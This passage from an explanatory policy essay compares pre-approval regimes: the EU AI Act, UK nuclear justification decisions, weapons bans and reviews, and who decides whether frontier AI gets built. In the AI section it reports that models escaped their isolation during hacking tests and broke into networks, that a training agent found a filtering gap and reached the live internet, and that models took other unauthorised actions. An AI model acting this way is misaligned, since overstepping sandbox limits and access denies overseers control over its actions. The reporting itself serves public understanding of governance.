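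This was the only gap the review identified in the bans, and negotiators agreed to close it in the same month the report appeared. The last incident in the sample dates from May 2025, well before the Grok pictures, yet the Commission proposed no new bans when it presented the Omnibus that November. The process seems to have recorded a decision that politicians had already made for their own reasons. But the officials who ran it were reviewing a law that no authority had enforced, and a later review will have more evidence to draw on.

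### Trade-offs left to the standards bodies

Legislators decided whether to allow each practice but left much of the detail about acceptable performance to CEN and CENELEC, which are private standards bodies. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), argued that the real rule-making would probably happen there. They worried that these bodies had little experience of fundamental rights and that the people affected had little influence over them. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 per cent of the 143 members of the main AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies, slightly more than industry's share of the expert group in 2018.

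An invented example shows why critics think rights are at stake. An employer uses a program to choose whom to interview from two ethnic groups of 100 applicants each. In group A, 50 applicants are suited to the job, and in group B, 20 are. In both groups, the program picks 80 per cent of the suited applicants and 10 per cent of the unsuited ones.

| | Suited applicants picked | Unsuited applicants picked | Total interviews |
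|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45 |
| Group B | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 24 |

The program is fair by one measure, because it makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but unfair by another, because it invites almost twice as many people from group A. To invite 45 people from each group, it would have to pick at least 25 unsuited applicants from group B. That is nearly a third of the unsuited applicants in that group, compared with a tenth in group A. The employer can't have both kinds of equality while the groups differ in how many applicants are suited to the job. That difference may itself come from past discrimination, for instance in schools, and measuring the program can't determine who should bear the burden of it. A committee that writes a standard requiring one measure of fairness is therefore settling a dispute about equal treatment, though most of the people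 affected will never hear of the committee.

Defenders of the system reply that the committees work under public control. The Commission requests and vets each standard, and can adopt its own common specifications if the committees fail. Parliament or a national government can formally object to a standard it considers inadequate. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so judges can interpret them. Legislators also settled some trade-offs themselves, such as by allowing providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data like ethnicity when needed to detect bias.

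Another practical defence is that Parliament could not have written an error rate for every kind of software into the Act, and any figure it chose would soon have been out of date. People with technical knowledge have to set these figures, and many of them work for the companies that build the systems.

The reply is more persuasive about procedure than about substance. The Commission checks a standard against a law that requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which gives officials little basis for rejecting the committee's choice. Companies may depart from a standard, but most will probably follow it to keep the presumption of conformity. Still, the committees had not finished a standard on bias by October 2026, and the high-risk rules for recruitment software are a year away, so legislators who think they should choose between kinds of equality still have time to do so.

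## How nuclear and weapons law decide before testing

The EU's AI Act allows an AI practice unless lawmakers have banned it. Radiation law has the opposite default. In Britain, nobody may begin a new kind of activity that exposes people to radiation until a minister has found that it does more good than harm. Weapons law is closer to the AI Act, since a new weapon is lawful unless a rule forbids it. But governments have occasionally banned a weapon before armies used it much.

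### Three principles in order

Most countries base their radiation law on three principles recommended by the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts. Justification comes first, and means that nobody should adopt a new practice unless its benefit to the people exposed or to society offsets the harm from its radiation. Optimisation comes next, and means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking costs and social factors into account. Dose limits then cap what any one person may receive, however useful the practice is. In Britain the limit is 20 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) a year for people who work with radiation and 1 mSv for everyone else, not counting natural radiation and medical treatment.

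The later principles lead to compliance testing because an inspector can check doses against a limit. Justification has to come earlier because regulators assume that any dose, however small, slightly raises the risk of cancer. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *The reasons for the Secretary of State's Decision as Justifying Authority* (2010) puts the risk of fatal cancer from 1 mSv a year at 1 in 20,000 a year. A new nuclear power station is allowed to give its most exposed neighbours at most 0.3 mSv a year, a risk of about 1 in 67,000 a year. If 1,000 people received that dose every year for 60 years, about one of them would die of cancer as a result. Real doses are far lower for nearly everyone, but a station that meets every limit may still do a little harm, so someone has to decide whether the electricity is worth it.

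British law rules out a few products in advance by banning the deliberate addition of radioactive material to toys and jewellery. A toy made to glow this way would be illegal even if it gave off a thousandth of the legal dose limit, presumably because lawmakers thought a glowing toy was not worth any extra risk.

### How a new practice gets permission

In Britain, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2004) forbid anyone to carry out a new class or type of practice until the government has found it justified, meaning that its benefit to individuals or society outweighs the damage it may do to health. A practice is new if nobody lawfully carried it out in the United Kingdom before 6 February 2018. Older practices can continue without a decision, though a minister must consider reviewing one if important new evidence about it appears.

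Anyone can apply to have a new practice justified. BEIS's official guidance, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019), makes the applicant responsible for supplying enough information for a decision. The application must describe the practice and how widely people would use it, estimate the harm from radiation to workers and the public, and set out other benefits and drawbacks, including waste and the cost of eventual closure. It does not have to compare the practice with other ways of getting the same benefit. The guidance advises people to apply "before significant expenditure has been made". Applying this early would reduce the pressure of sunk costs.

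The minister who decides must consult the health, safety, food and environment agencies, and may consult the public or hold an inquiry. The minister has no formula for the decision, and BEIS acknowledges that comparing benefits and harms is "likely to be subjective" in most cases, because the benefits may be entirely economic and the harms entirely radiological.

Approving a new practice takes more steps than refusing one. A minister can refuse a practice with a written decision, but must make regulations to approve it, and any conditions go in those regulations. The minister publishes the reasons in both cases. Someone who goes ahead without permission can receive a notice to stop, and ignoring the notice is a crime.

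A safety assessment cannot replace this decision. In February 2022, British regulators finished assessing a Chinese-designed reactor, the UK HPR1000, and accepted the design. But the government's register lists no application to justify it, so nobody may generate power with one in Britain. Justification does not guarantee approval either, because a justified reactor still needs a site licence, environmental permits and planning consent.

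### The Rolls-Royce decision

The most recent reactor to go through the process is Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor, meant to be assembled from factory-built parts. The Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied in July 2024. World Nuclear News' *Regulatory justification for Rolls‑Royce SMR* (2026) reports that Emma Reynolds, the environment secretary, found it justified. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation application register* (2013), which officials still update, dates her decision to 13 March 2026. The decision takes effect through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve.

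The UK government's *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority* sets out what the Secretary of State weighed and leaves many details to later decisions by regulators and others.

| Subject | Finding | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Lifetime emissions similar to those of renewables | How efficiently the small core uses fuel |
| Electricity | Reliable supply, with less need for imports | What the electricity will cost |
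| Radiation | At most 0.3 mSv a year for the most exposed neighbours | Final doses, once the design is complete |
| Accidents | Low risk, though a large one could cost tens of billions of pounds | The safety regulator's approval before construction |
| Waste | Manageable, though one reactor makes more of the most radioactive kinds per unit of energy than a large plant | Exact quantities, and a place to bury it |
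| Wildlife and water | Harm within acceptable limits | Effects at each site |

Waste is perhaps the hardest item to accept on trust. Operators expect to remove about ten tonnes of spent fuel every 18 months, or 400 tonnes over 60 years. Britain has no underground site for it yet. Reynolds relied on the country's experience of storing similar fuel safely and on the continuing search for a site.

The public consultation drew 50 responses, 40 of them from individuals. Officials asked whether the practice was new, whether they had defined it suitably, and whether the application contained enough information. They did not ask whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The government had said it expected to consult again on a proposed decision, as it had done for earlier reactors in 2009–10. It dropped that plan because it thought the evidence was so clear that another consultation "would not serve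 a useful purpose". That reasoning is weak, since people who weighed the benefits and harms differently might have explained why.

A compliance test usually assumes that the practice is already permitted. Here the minister relied partly on future compliance to permit the practice, since one of her two reasons for expecting little harm to health was that regulators would keep the reactor within dose limits. This is not quite circular, because the Office for Nuclear Regulation can still refuse a design or stop work at a site. But if a minister may assume that later checks will succeed, it is hard to see how an ordinary reactor could be refused permission at this stage.

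### The record of approvals and refusals

Ministers had already justified three other reactors. They approved two of them, the French EPR and the American AP1000, on the same day in October 2010. For the EPR, the energy secretary relied on much the same benefits as Reynolds did later, and admitted to balancing things that were "not obviously comparable". Some respondents to the consultation wanted him to wait until more was known about the design. He replied that a decision made before a practice begins is always made without full information, and that ministers could review it if important new evidence appeared.

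The third approval, in December 2014, was for the ABWR, a boiling water reactor from Hitachi-GE. Britain had no commercial experience of boiling water reactors, although Japan had run ABWRs since 1996.

| Design | Application | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | June 2008 | October 2010 | Under construction at two sites |
| AP1000 | June 2008 | October 2010 | Passed its safety assessment, but nobody has built one in Britain |
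| ABWR | February 2014 | December 2014 | Passed its safety assessment, but Hitachi abandoned the project in 2020 |
| Rolls-Royce | July 2024 | March 2026 | Planned for Wylfa in Wales, with a final investment decision expected in 2029 |

British ministers have never refused a reactor under these rules. The register kept by the Justification Application Centre (2014), with later updates, shows that between 2004 and March 2026 they found five practices justified and one not justified. Four of the five were reactors, and the other was the use of X-rays to help assess the age of people who say they are children. Applicants withdrew seven other applications, and officials found that seven more concerned practices that already existed. One of those was a 2006 challenge by Greenpeace to the transport of spent nuclear fuel, so opponents of a practice can use the procedure too.

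The one refusal concerned a gas meter in which the firm Sentec wanted to measure flow with a small radioactive source of the kind found in smoke detectors. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Justification Decision on an application for the use of an ionising source* (2013) accepted that doses in normal use would probably be very low. But the department's advisers worried that mercury in the gas supply might slowly damage the source inside people's homes and cause an unnoticed leak. Sentec had supplied calculations and published research but no physical tests in the relevant conditions, so the advisers could not be confident about the risk.

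The only refusal since 2004 was based partly on missing test results. Under a default ban, that uncertainty counts against the applicant. A minister can more easily approve something uncertain when a strong regulator will examine it later. The department could have left similar doubts about a reactor to the safety regulator, but radioactive sources in homes do not come under environmental regulation, and nobody would have monitored each meter for 20 years.

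The department also counted benefits more strictly for Sentec's meter than for the Rolls-Royce reactor. It would not credit the meter with all the advantages of smart meters, because other ways of measuring gas could deliver most of them. In 2026, the government counted low-carbon electricity as a major benefit of the reactor without subtracting what wind or solar power could supply. It expects that electricity demand may more than double by 2050, and it values a source that runs in all weathers. These reasons partly justify the difference, but Sentec might still fairly have objected to it.

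The Justification Application Centre's *Justification Register* (2012) includes an older list of ten decisions made before the current rules. Nine were approvals, and the other, in 1995, was the refusal of a radioactive attachment for lightning conductors. Scientists had not shown that the attachment worked better than an ordinary rod. Both products that Britain has refused under justification, this attachment and a meter, had conventional alternatives.

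### Ministers as judges of their own policy

Critics can fairly object that ministers who want nuclear power have been deciding whether it is justified. In 2010 the energy department both set nuclear policy and made the justification decision. It listed justification among the "facilitative actions" the government would take to help companies build power stations. The energy secretary, Chris Huhne, had called nuclear power a failed technology before he took office, but he approved both reactors and turned down requests for a public inquiry. His government's policy seems to have mattered more than his earlier opinion.

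Since 2018, the regulations have required the person who decides to be functionally separate from anyone promoting or using the practice, so the environment secretary rather than the energy secretary decided on the Rolls-Royce reactor. The separation is limited because both ministers sit in the same cabinet. By the time Reynolds decided, a public agency had awarded a grant of up to £210 million for the design, a state-owned company had chosen it for Britain's first small reactors, and the government had announced the site. A refusal would have disrupted these plans.

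Two decisions about X-ray scanners show how little separation there can be between applicant and approver. In March 2018 the prison service, part of the Ministry of Justice, asked to keep using body scanners on prisoners suspected of hiding contraband. Border Force, part of the Home Office, asked to X-ray people suspected of smuggling. The UK government's *Annex 1* records that the Home Office approved the prison service's request and the Ministry of Justice approved Border Force's. Both requests arrived on 21 March and were approved on 29 March. The practices may well have been worthwhile, but each department needed the other's approval, so neither was well placed to refuse.

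The best argument for letting a minister decide is that someone has to judge how much a country wants nuclear electricity, and an elected minister has a better claim to do that than an engineer. Ministers must publish their reasons, Parliament can reject the regulations, and courts can check whether the minister followed the law. An independent commission would have less to gain from approval, but also less authority to make that value judgement.

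The record of approvals doesn't prove bias, either, because a reactor application takes a lot of work to prepare and companies are unlikely to start one when they expect a refusal. But when every reactor has been approved, outsiders have little evidence that the procedure could end in a refusal. Its more visible effects have been to make ministers explain their decisions and to give opponents something specific to challenge.

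The legal test also gives little weight to objections of principle, because it weighs benefits against damage to health. Suppose someone objects that a government should not X-ray a young asylum seeker for any reason except her own medical care. The dose from a dental X-ray is tiny, so this objection would barely affect the harm side of the balance. Counting the objection as a social harm would not satisfy the person who made it, just as it would not satisfy the trade unionist who opposes mood-reading software. Weapons law can more easily accommodate the view that some things are wrong whatever their benefits.

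### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995, at a conference in Vienna, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. It was the first time since 1868, when European governments renounced small exploding bullets, that states had banned a weapon of real military interest before armies used it widely.

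Blinding laser weapons were close to ready. A Chinese company was advertising a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people as well as jam optical sights, but the Pentagon cancelled it that same autumn. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then brought together eye doctors, laser specialists, lawyers and soldiers to study it.

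Blinding laser weapons could be judged without testing them on people, because doctors already knew from accidents and animal experiments what a strong laser does to the retina, and that they could seldom repair the damage. Supporters of a ban argued that blinding someone for life causes more suffering than is needed to take a soldier out of a battle. Opponents answered that most soldiers would rather be blind than dead. The ICRC replied that the lasers would mostly add to the number of people disabled, because armies would keep using guns and shells too. A more accurate or reliable laser would have been no more acceptable, since the objection was to the blinding itself.

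The protocol on blinding laser weapons forbids using or transferring them, but does not explicitly forbid making them. It covers only weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, even though some of these can blind by accident. Permanent blindness means an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent on an eye test to seeing less at 20 feet than a person with normal sight sees at 200. As with the EU's ban on nudification systems, lawmakers decided whether the practice was acceptable and left a factual test to determine what the ban covers.

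### The legal review of new weapons

States seldom agree to ban a whole type of weapon. Where no such ban exists, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a government that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it also reviews its weapons.

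The reviewers, usually military lawyers with technical advisers, first check whether a specific treaty bans the weapon. They then check it against general rules, which require that it not cause unnecessary suffering and that soldiers be able to aim it at military targets and limit its effects. Since the reviewers apply existing law, their work is a form of compliance testing. It most resembles internal control under the AI Act, because the government that wants the weapon also reviews it. Article 36 does not require anyone to publish the result, and no international body checks it. Only a minority of governments are known to have a regular review procedure.

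Suppose an army submits for review a drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles without a person selecting each one. In trials, it recognises 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for them.

| Place | Armoured vehicles present | Civilian vehicles present | Armoured vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 20 | 50 | 19 | 1 |
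| Edge of a city | 20 | 1,000 | 19 | 20 |

The drone is equally accurate in the desert and near the city, but near the city it attacks more civilian vehicles than military ones. A careful reviewer could approve it for the desert only. The reviewer would still have to decide whether attacking one civilian vehicle is acceptable, because no treaty sets a permitted error rate.

A lower error rate could not satisfy someone who thinks that no machine should choose whom to kill. A reviewer might consider that objection under the Martens clause, an old provision that appeals to humanity and the public conscience where no treaty applies. Governments disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon unlawful, so a reviewer who relied on it would be deciding a question that states have not settled.

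### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and a formal group of government experts has worked on them since 2017. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution encouraging further work, and three voted against.

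The CCW works by consensus, however, so any member can block a decision. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026, and many governments hoped it would start negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling its contents or whether it would be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that the treaty's 128 members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

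According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), the experts will continue drafting a text on autonomous weapons until 2028 and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Campaigners were angry, and Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots pointed out that armies already use such technology on the battlefield.

Russia and the United States have long argued that existing law is enough if governments apply it properly. In effect, they would rely on Article 36 reviews without first deciding whether a weapon should exist at all. That position is coherent for someone who thinks a machine may choose human targets if it follows the rules. It doesn't address the objection of people who reject that premise, and they have no forum where they can outvote those who accept it.

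The consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the ban on blinding lasers passed under the same rule. In 1995 blinding lasers were a narrow, easily defined category, few armies depended on them, and the United States had given up its own rifle-mounted version. Autonomous weapons range from missile defences to drones that hunt individual soldiers, and major powers have invested heavily in them. The contrast between the two cases is better evidence than the British reactors that waiting makes refusal harder.

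Governments that want a ban could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, after the convention's members had failed to agree on a ban. But those treaties bind only the countries that join them, and Russia, China and the United States joined neither.

### Defaults, grounds and records

These procedures differ most sharply in what happens when nobody reaches a decision.

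| Procedure | If there is no decision | What the body can refuse | Grounds | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK justification | The practice stays banned | A whole new practice | Benefit weighed against damage to health | Register and published reasons |
| Weapons treaty talks | The weapon stays lawful unless existing law forbids it | A whole type of weapon, if no state objects | Any that states accept, including humanity | Treaty texts and final reports |
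| Article 36 review | No outside body steps in | One weapon, or some uses of it | Existing law | Usually none |
| Notified body under the AI Act | A provider that needs its certificate cannot sell the system | One system | The Act's requirements | No public list of refusals |

Delay helps whoever benefits from the rule that applies until a decision is made. Sentec could not sell its meter while officials considered it, so it had good reason to supply evidence quickly. A government has little reason to hurry if it can keep building autonomous weapons while diplomats argue over wording. A system that needs a notified body's certificate also cannot be sold until it gets one, but the body could not refuse the certificate on the grounds that nobody should make such a system.

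The public record lets outsiders judge the people who make the decisions. The British register shows that ministers have approved every reactor put to them, and it gives their reasons for turning down the meter. Outsiders can't make a similar count of Article 36 reviews, so a government's assurance that it takes them seriously is almost impossible to check.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

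Although these bodies decide before testing a particular product, they have often had a long record of similar products to draw on. The Rolls-Royce reactor uses the same type of fuel and basic technology as existing plants, which have thousands of reactor-years of experience. Laser injuries to the eye were well understood by 1995. A minister asked to justify an AI capability that no earlier system had, or to approve the first heritable genome edit, would be much closer to guessing.

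Radiation is also unusually easy to measure. Officials can add up doses from a power station, a hospital and a gas meter in one unit, and they have a rough estimate of how many cancers a given dose will cause. AI systems can harm people through fraud, surveillance, unfair decisions or help with weapons, and these harms have no common unit.

Deciding what counts as one practice is a more practical difficulty. BEIS expects the uses within a class to have broadly similar benefits and harms, so that one decision can cover them all. That works for a reactor, which produces heat and electricity wherever it is built, but the same general-purpose AI model can tutor a child and write malware. If ministers justified the whole model, they would be approving uses that nobody had weighed, while justifying each use separately would mean handling thousands of applications. The British register lists only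 about 25 in its first 20 years.

Reactors are also slow to build and hard to hide. The Rolls-Royce decision took 20 months, which hardly mattered for a plant that will not supply electricity until the mid-2030s. AI developers release new models every few months, and people can copy a downloadable one across borders in minutes. A country could still ban the use of a particular kind of AI system, but it would need a faster procedure and a way to find people who ignored the ban.

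## Who decides whether frontier AI capabilities are built

British ministers have to justify a new kind of nuclear reactor, but no one in Britain or the United States has been given that job for AI. A company needs money, chips and electricity to train a model more capable than any before it, but no official has to agree that the model should exist. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their work, and their explanations show what they thought they were deciding.

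### OpenAI's pauses and release reviews

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models escaped the systems meant to isolate them in July, while the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week training pause and said its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, would stay on hold until staff had run smaller experiments and gathered more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

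A second pause began in September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but on the 20th it found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which those models used tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for other gaps.

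OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). It resumed on 1 October, with its frontier training cut off from the live internet.

During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at completing tasks and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

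These were all decisions about when and how to proceed. OpenAI identified a fault or shortfall, said roughly what would fix it, and carried on once it was satisfied. Nobody at the company raised the possibility that it should not make a more persistent agent at all.

The review process has the same limit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes one review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff and another before public release. The model already exists by the first review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for earlier scrutiny, with structured safety documents required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. That could catch a dangerous model while it is still in training, but the documents would cover only the risks and not what anyone stood to gain from the model.

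### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's November delay comes closer to a decision about whether to build, because it applied to a model that did not yet exist. The company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" and that no incident had prompted the change. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

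So the company could, in principle, keep extending the delay until it amounted to a refusal, but Amodei doesn't describe it that way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, he recalls deciding years ago that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*", and he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he likewise explains that pacing means companies take enough time to make models safe and outsiders confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training or technical progress.

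A six-week delay is long by the industry's standards, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but its effect is small compared with the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic. Even if the delay had stopped all of the company's progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would still have brought as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Much of the research continued during the delay.

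Anthropic had already slowed some work after Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that each team could return to its old job only after meeting set security criteria.

Companies have also withheld finished models as too dangerous to release. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a commentator's newsletter, gives two examples. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, then released it in stages over the same year. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because it could find thousands of unpatched security holes in widely used software. Two months later the company released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of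 Mythos with safeguards that block high-risk requests. Both companies built their models before deciding to withhold them, and the public got some form of each within a year.

Amodei's second essay contains one answer to whether AI should be built. He gives the belief that AI can be built safely as a reason not to stop, then adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken at face value, this is a commitment to refuse to build AI under that condition. But in his argument against stopping, he does not say what evidence would change Anthropic's mind, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had reached that point.

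#### Critics of self-restraint

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step but that the public needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic was poorly placed to judge how fast the race should go because it was ahead and about to sell shares to the public.

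The objection applies more to present practice than to Amodei's proposals. In the second essay, he proposes laws that would require testing and block companies from training or deploying models that exceed certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match. A regulator with that power could stop a model from being built, which no American regulator can do now, but would still have to let the company proceed once the safeguards were good enough.

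Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race in order to improve everyone's standards. This doesn't show that the belief is false, but it does mean that the person best placed to act on evidence against it runs a company that depends on its being true.

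### Evaluators without a veto

Independent evaluators know more about unreleased models than almost anyone else outside the companies, but none of them can forbid a model. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and Parliament has given it no powers of its own. It relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing. In 2024 it said that it was not a regulator and was not responsible for release decisions.

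Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the agency that tests facial recognition. The Trump administration removed "safety" from its name in June 2025. The center also works through voluntary agreements with developers and has no licensing power.

METR is a private nonprofit, so it has only the access that a company agrees to give it. A critical finding can embarrass a developer or give a regulator something to act on, but the developer may still lawfully train its next model.

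Amodei wants evaluators to work inside companies with the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic has begun doing this. Their role is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models and training methods. The September essay compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But a bank supervisor works for an authority that can restrict the bank's business or close it, whereas an embedded evaluator who thinks a training run should stop can only say so.

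The American government has mostly encouraged companies to handle these matters themselves. President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and oversight by boards of directors (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

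In June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the White House invoked national security authority to bar foreign nationals from using it or the more powerful Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign-born employees, according to The Next Web. It restricted who could use two existing models but did not address whether anyone should build such models. It is the closest any government has come to overruling a frontier developer, and it did not rest on a published threshold or test.

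### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

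The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model. It has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must send the state summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses only internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

SB 53 does not forbid any capability. Each company writes its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking them but not for setting them too high. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU AI Act, applies to models OpenAI has released and, for some risks, to models it uses internally. The framework largely does not cover the decision to start training a model.

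New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers.

Both states nearly enacted stronger rules. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in part that it ignored whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting, which is an argument for judging uses instead of models. The RAISE Act contained a similar bar on deployment when it passed the legislature in June 2025, but the changes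 agreed with Hochul removed it.

Even those clauses would have left the permission decision incomplete, because the developer would have been the first to judge whether the risk was unreasonable, and a court would probably have considered the question only after something went wrong. But the clauses would have given a state grounds to say that a model should not be on sale, even if its developer had fully followed its own plan.

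Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power covers only models on the European market, so a company could go on building and using the same model elsewhere.

| Body | Question it answers | Can it refuse a capability outright? | Has it done so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Is this model safe enough to keep training or to release? | Yes, by choice | No known frontier case, but it has paused training and delayed releases |
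| Anthropic | Are security and alignment good enough to go on? | Yes, by choice | No known frontier case, but it has delayed training and withheld a model |
| UK AI Security Institute | What can this model do, and do its safeguards hold? | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | What can this model do, especially to national security? | No | No |
| METR | Does the evidence support the company's claims? | No | No |
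| California, under SB 53 | Has the developer published a plan and followed it? | No | No, and the governor vetoed a stronger bill |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | Has the developer published its protocols and reported incidents? | No | No, and legislators removed a bar on deployment |
| European Commission | Does a model on the EU market pose too great a risk? | It can remove a model from the market, but not prevent its development | No known case |
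| White House, in June 2026 | Who may use these two models? | It restricted access to them | No |

Of the bodies in the table, only the companies can stop a model before it is built, and they would also lose the most by doing so. A legislature could take that power from them at any time by passing a law, which is the aim of the proposals to decide before building.

### Proposals to decide first

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including scientists, politicians and Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. This revived the term that the EU's expert group had dropped seven years earlier. The campaign's examples included giving AI control over nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human permission. Governments could forbid the use of AI to control nuclear weapons without changing any model,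 but self-copying is an ability that a developer might discover only after training a model. As of December 2026, governments have not reached such an agreement.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a shorter and stricter demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

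The two conditions are almost the same as those in the 2015 statement on embryo editing, and scientists soon dropped the second condition in that statement. Public buy-in is easier to achieve than consensus, since a referendum or an election could provide it. But the superintelligence statement doesn't name anyone to declare that either condition has been met. Scientists would also have to agree on the safety of a system that didn't exist yet, based on weaker systems that may behave differently.

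The statement is unusual because safety alone would not lift the ban. If every computer scientist agreed that superintelligence was controllable but the public did not want it, developers still could not go ahead. The company policies and state laws described above give the public no such say.

#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

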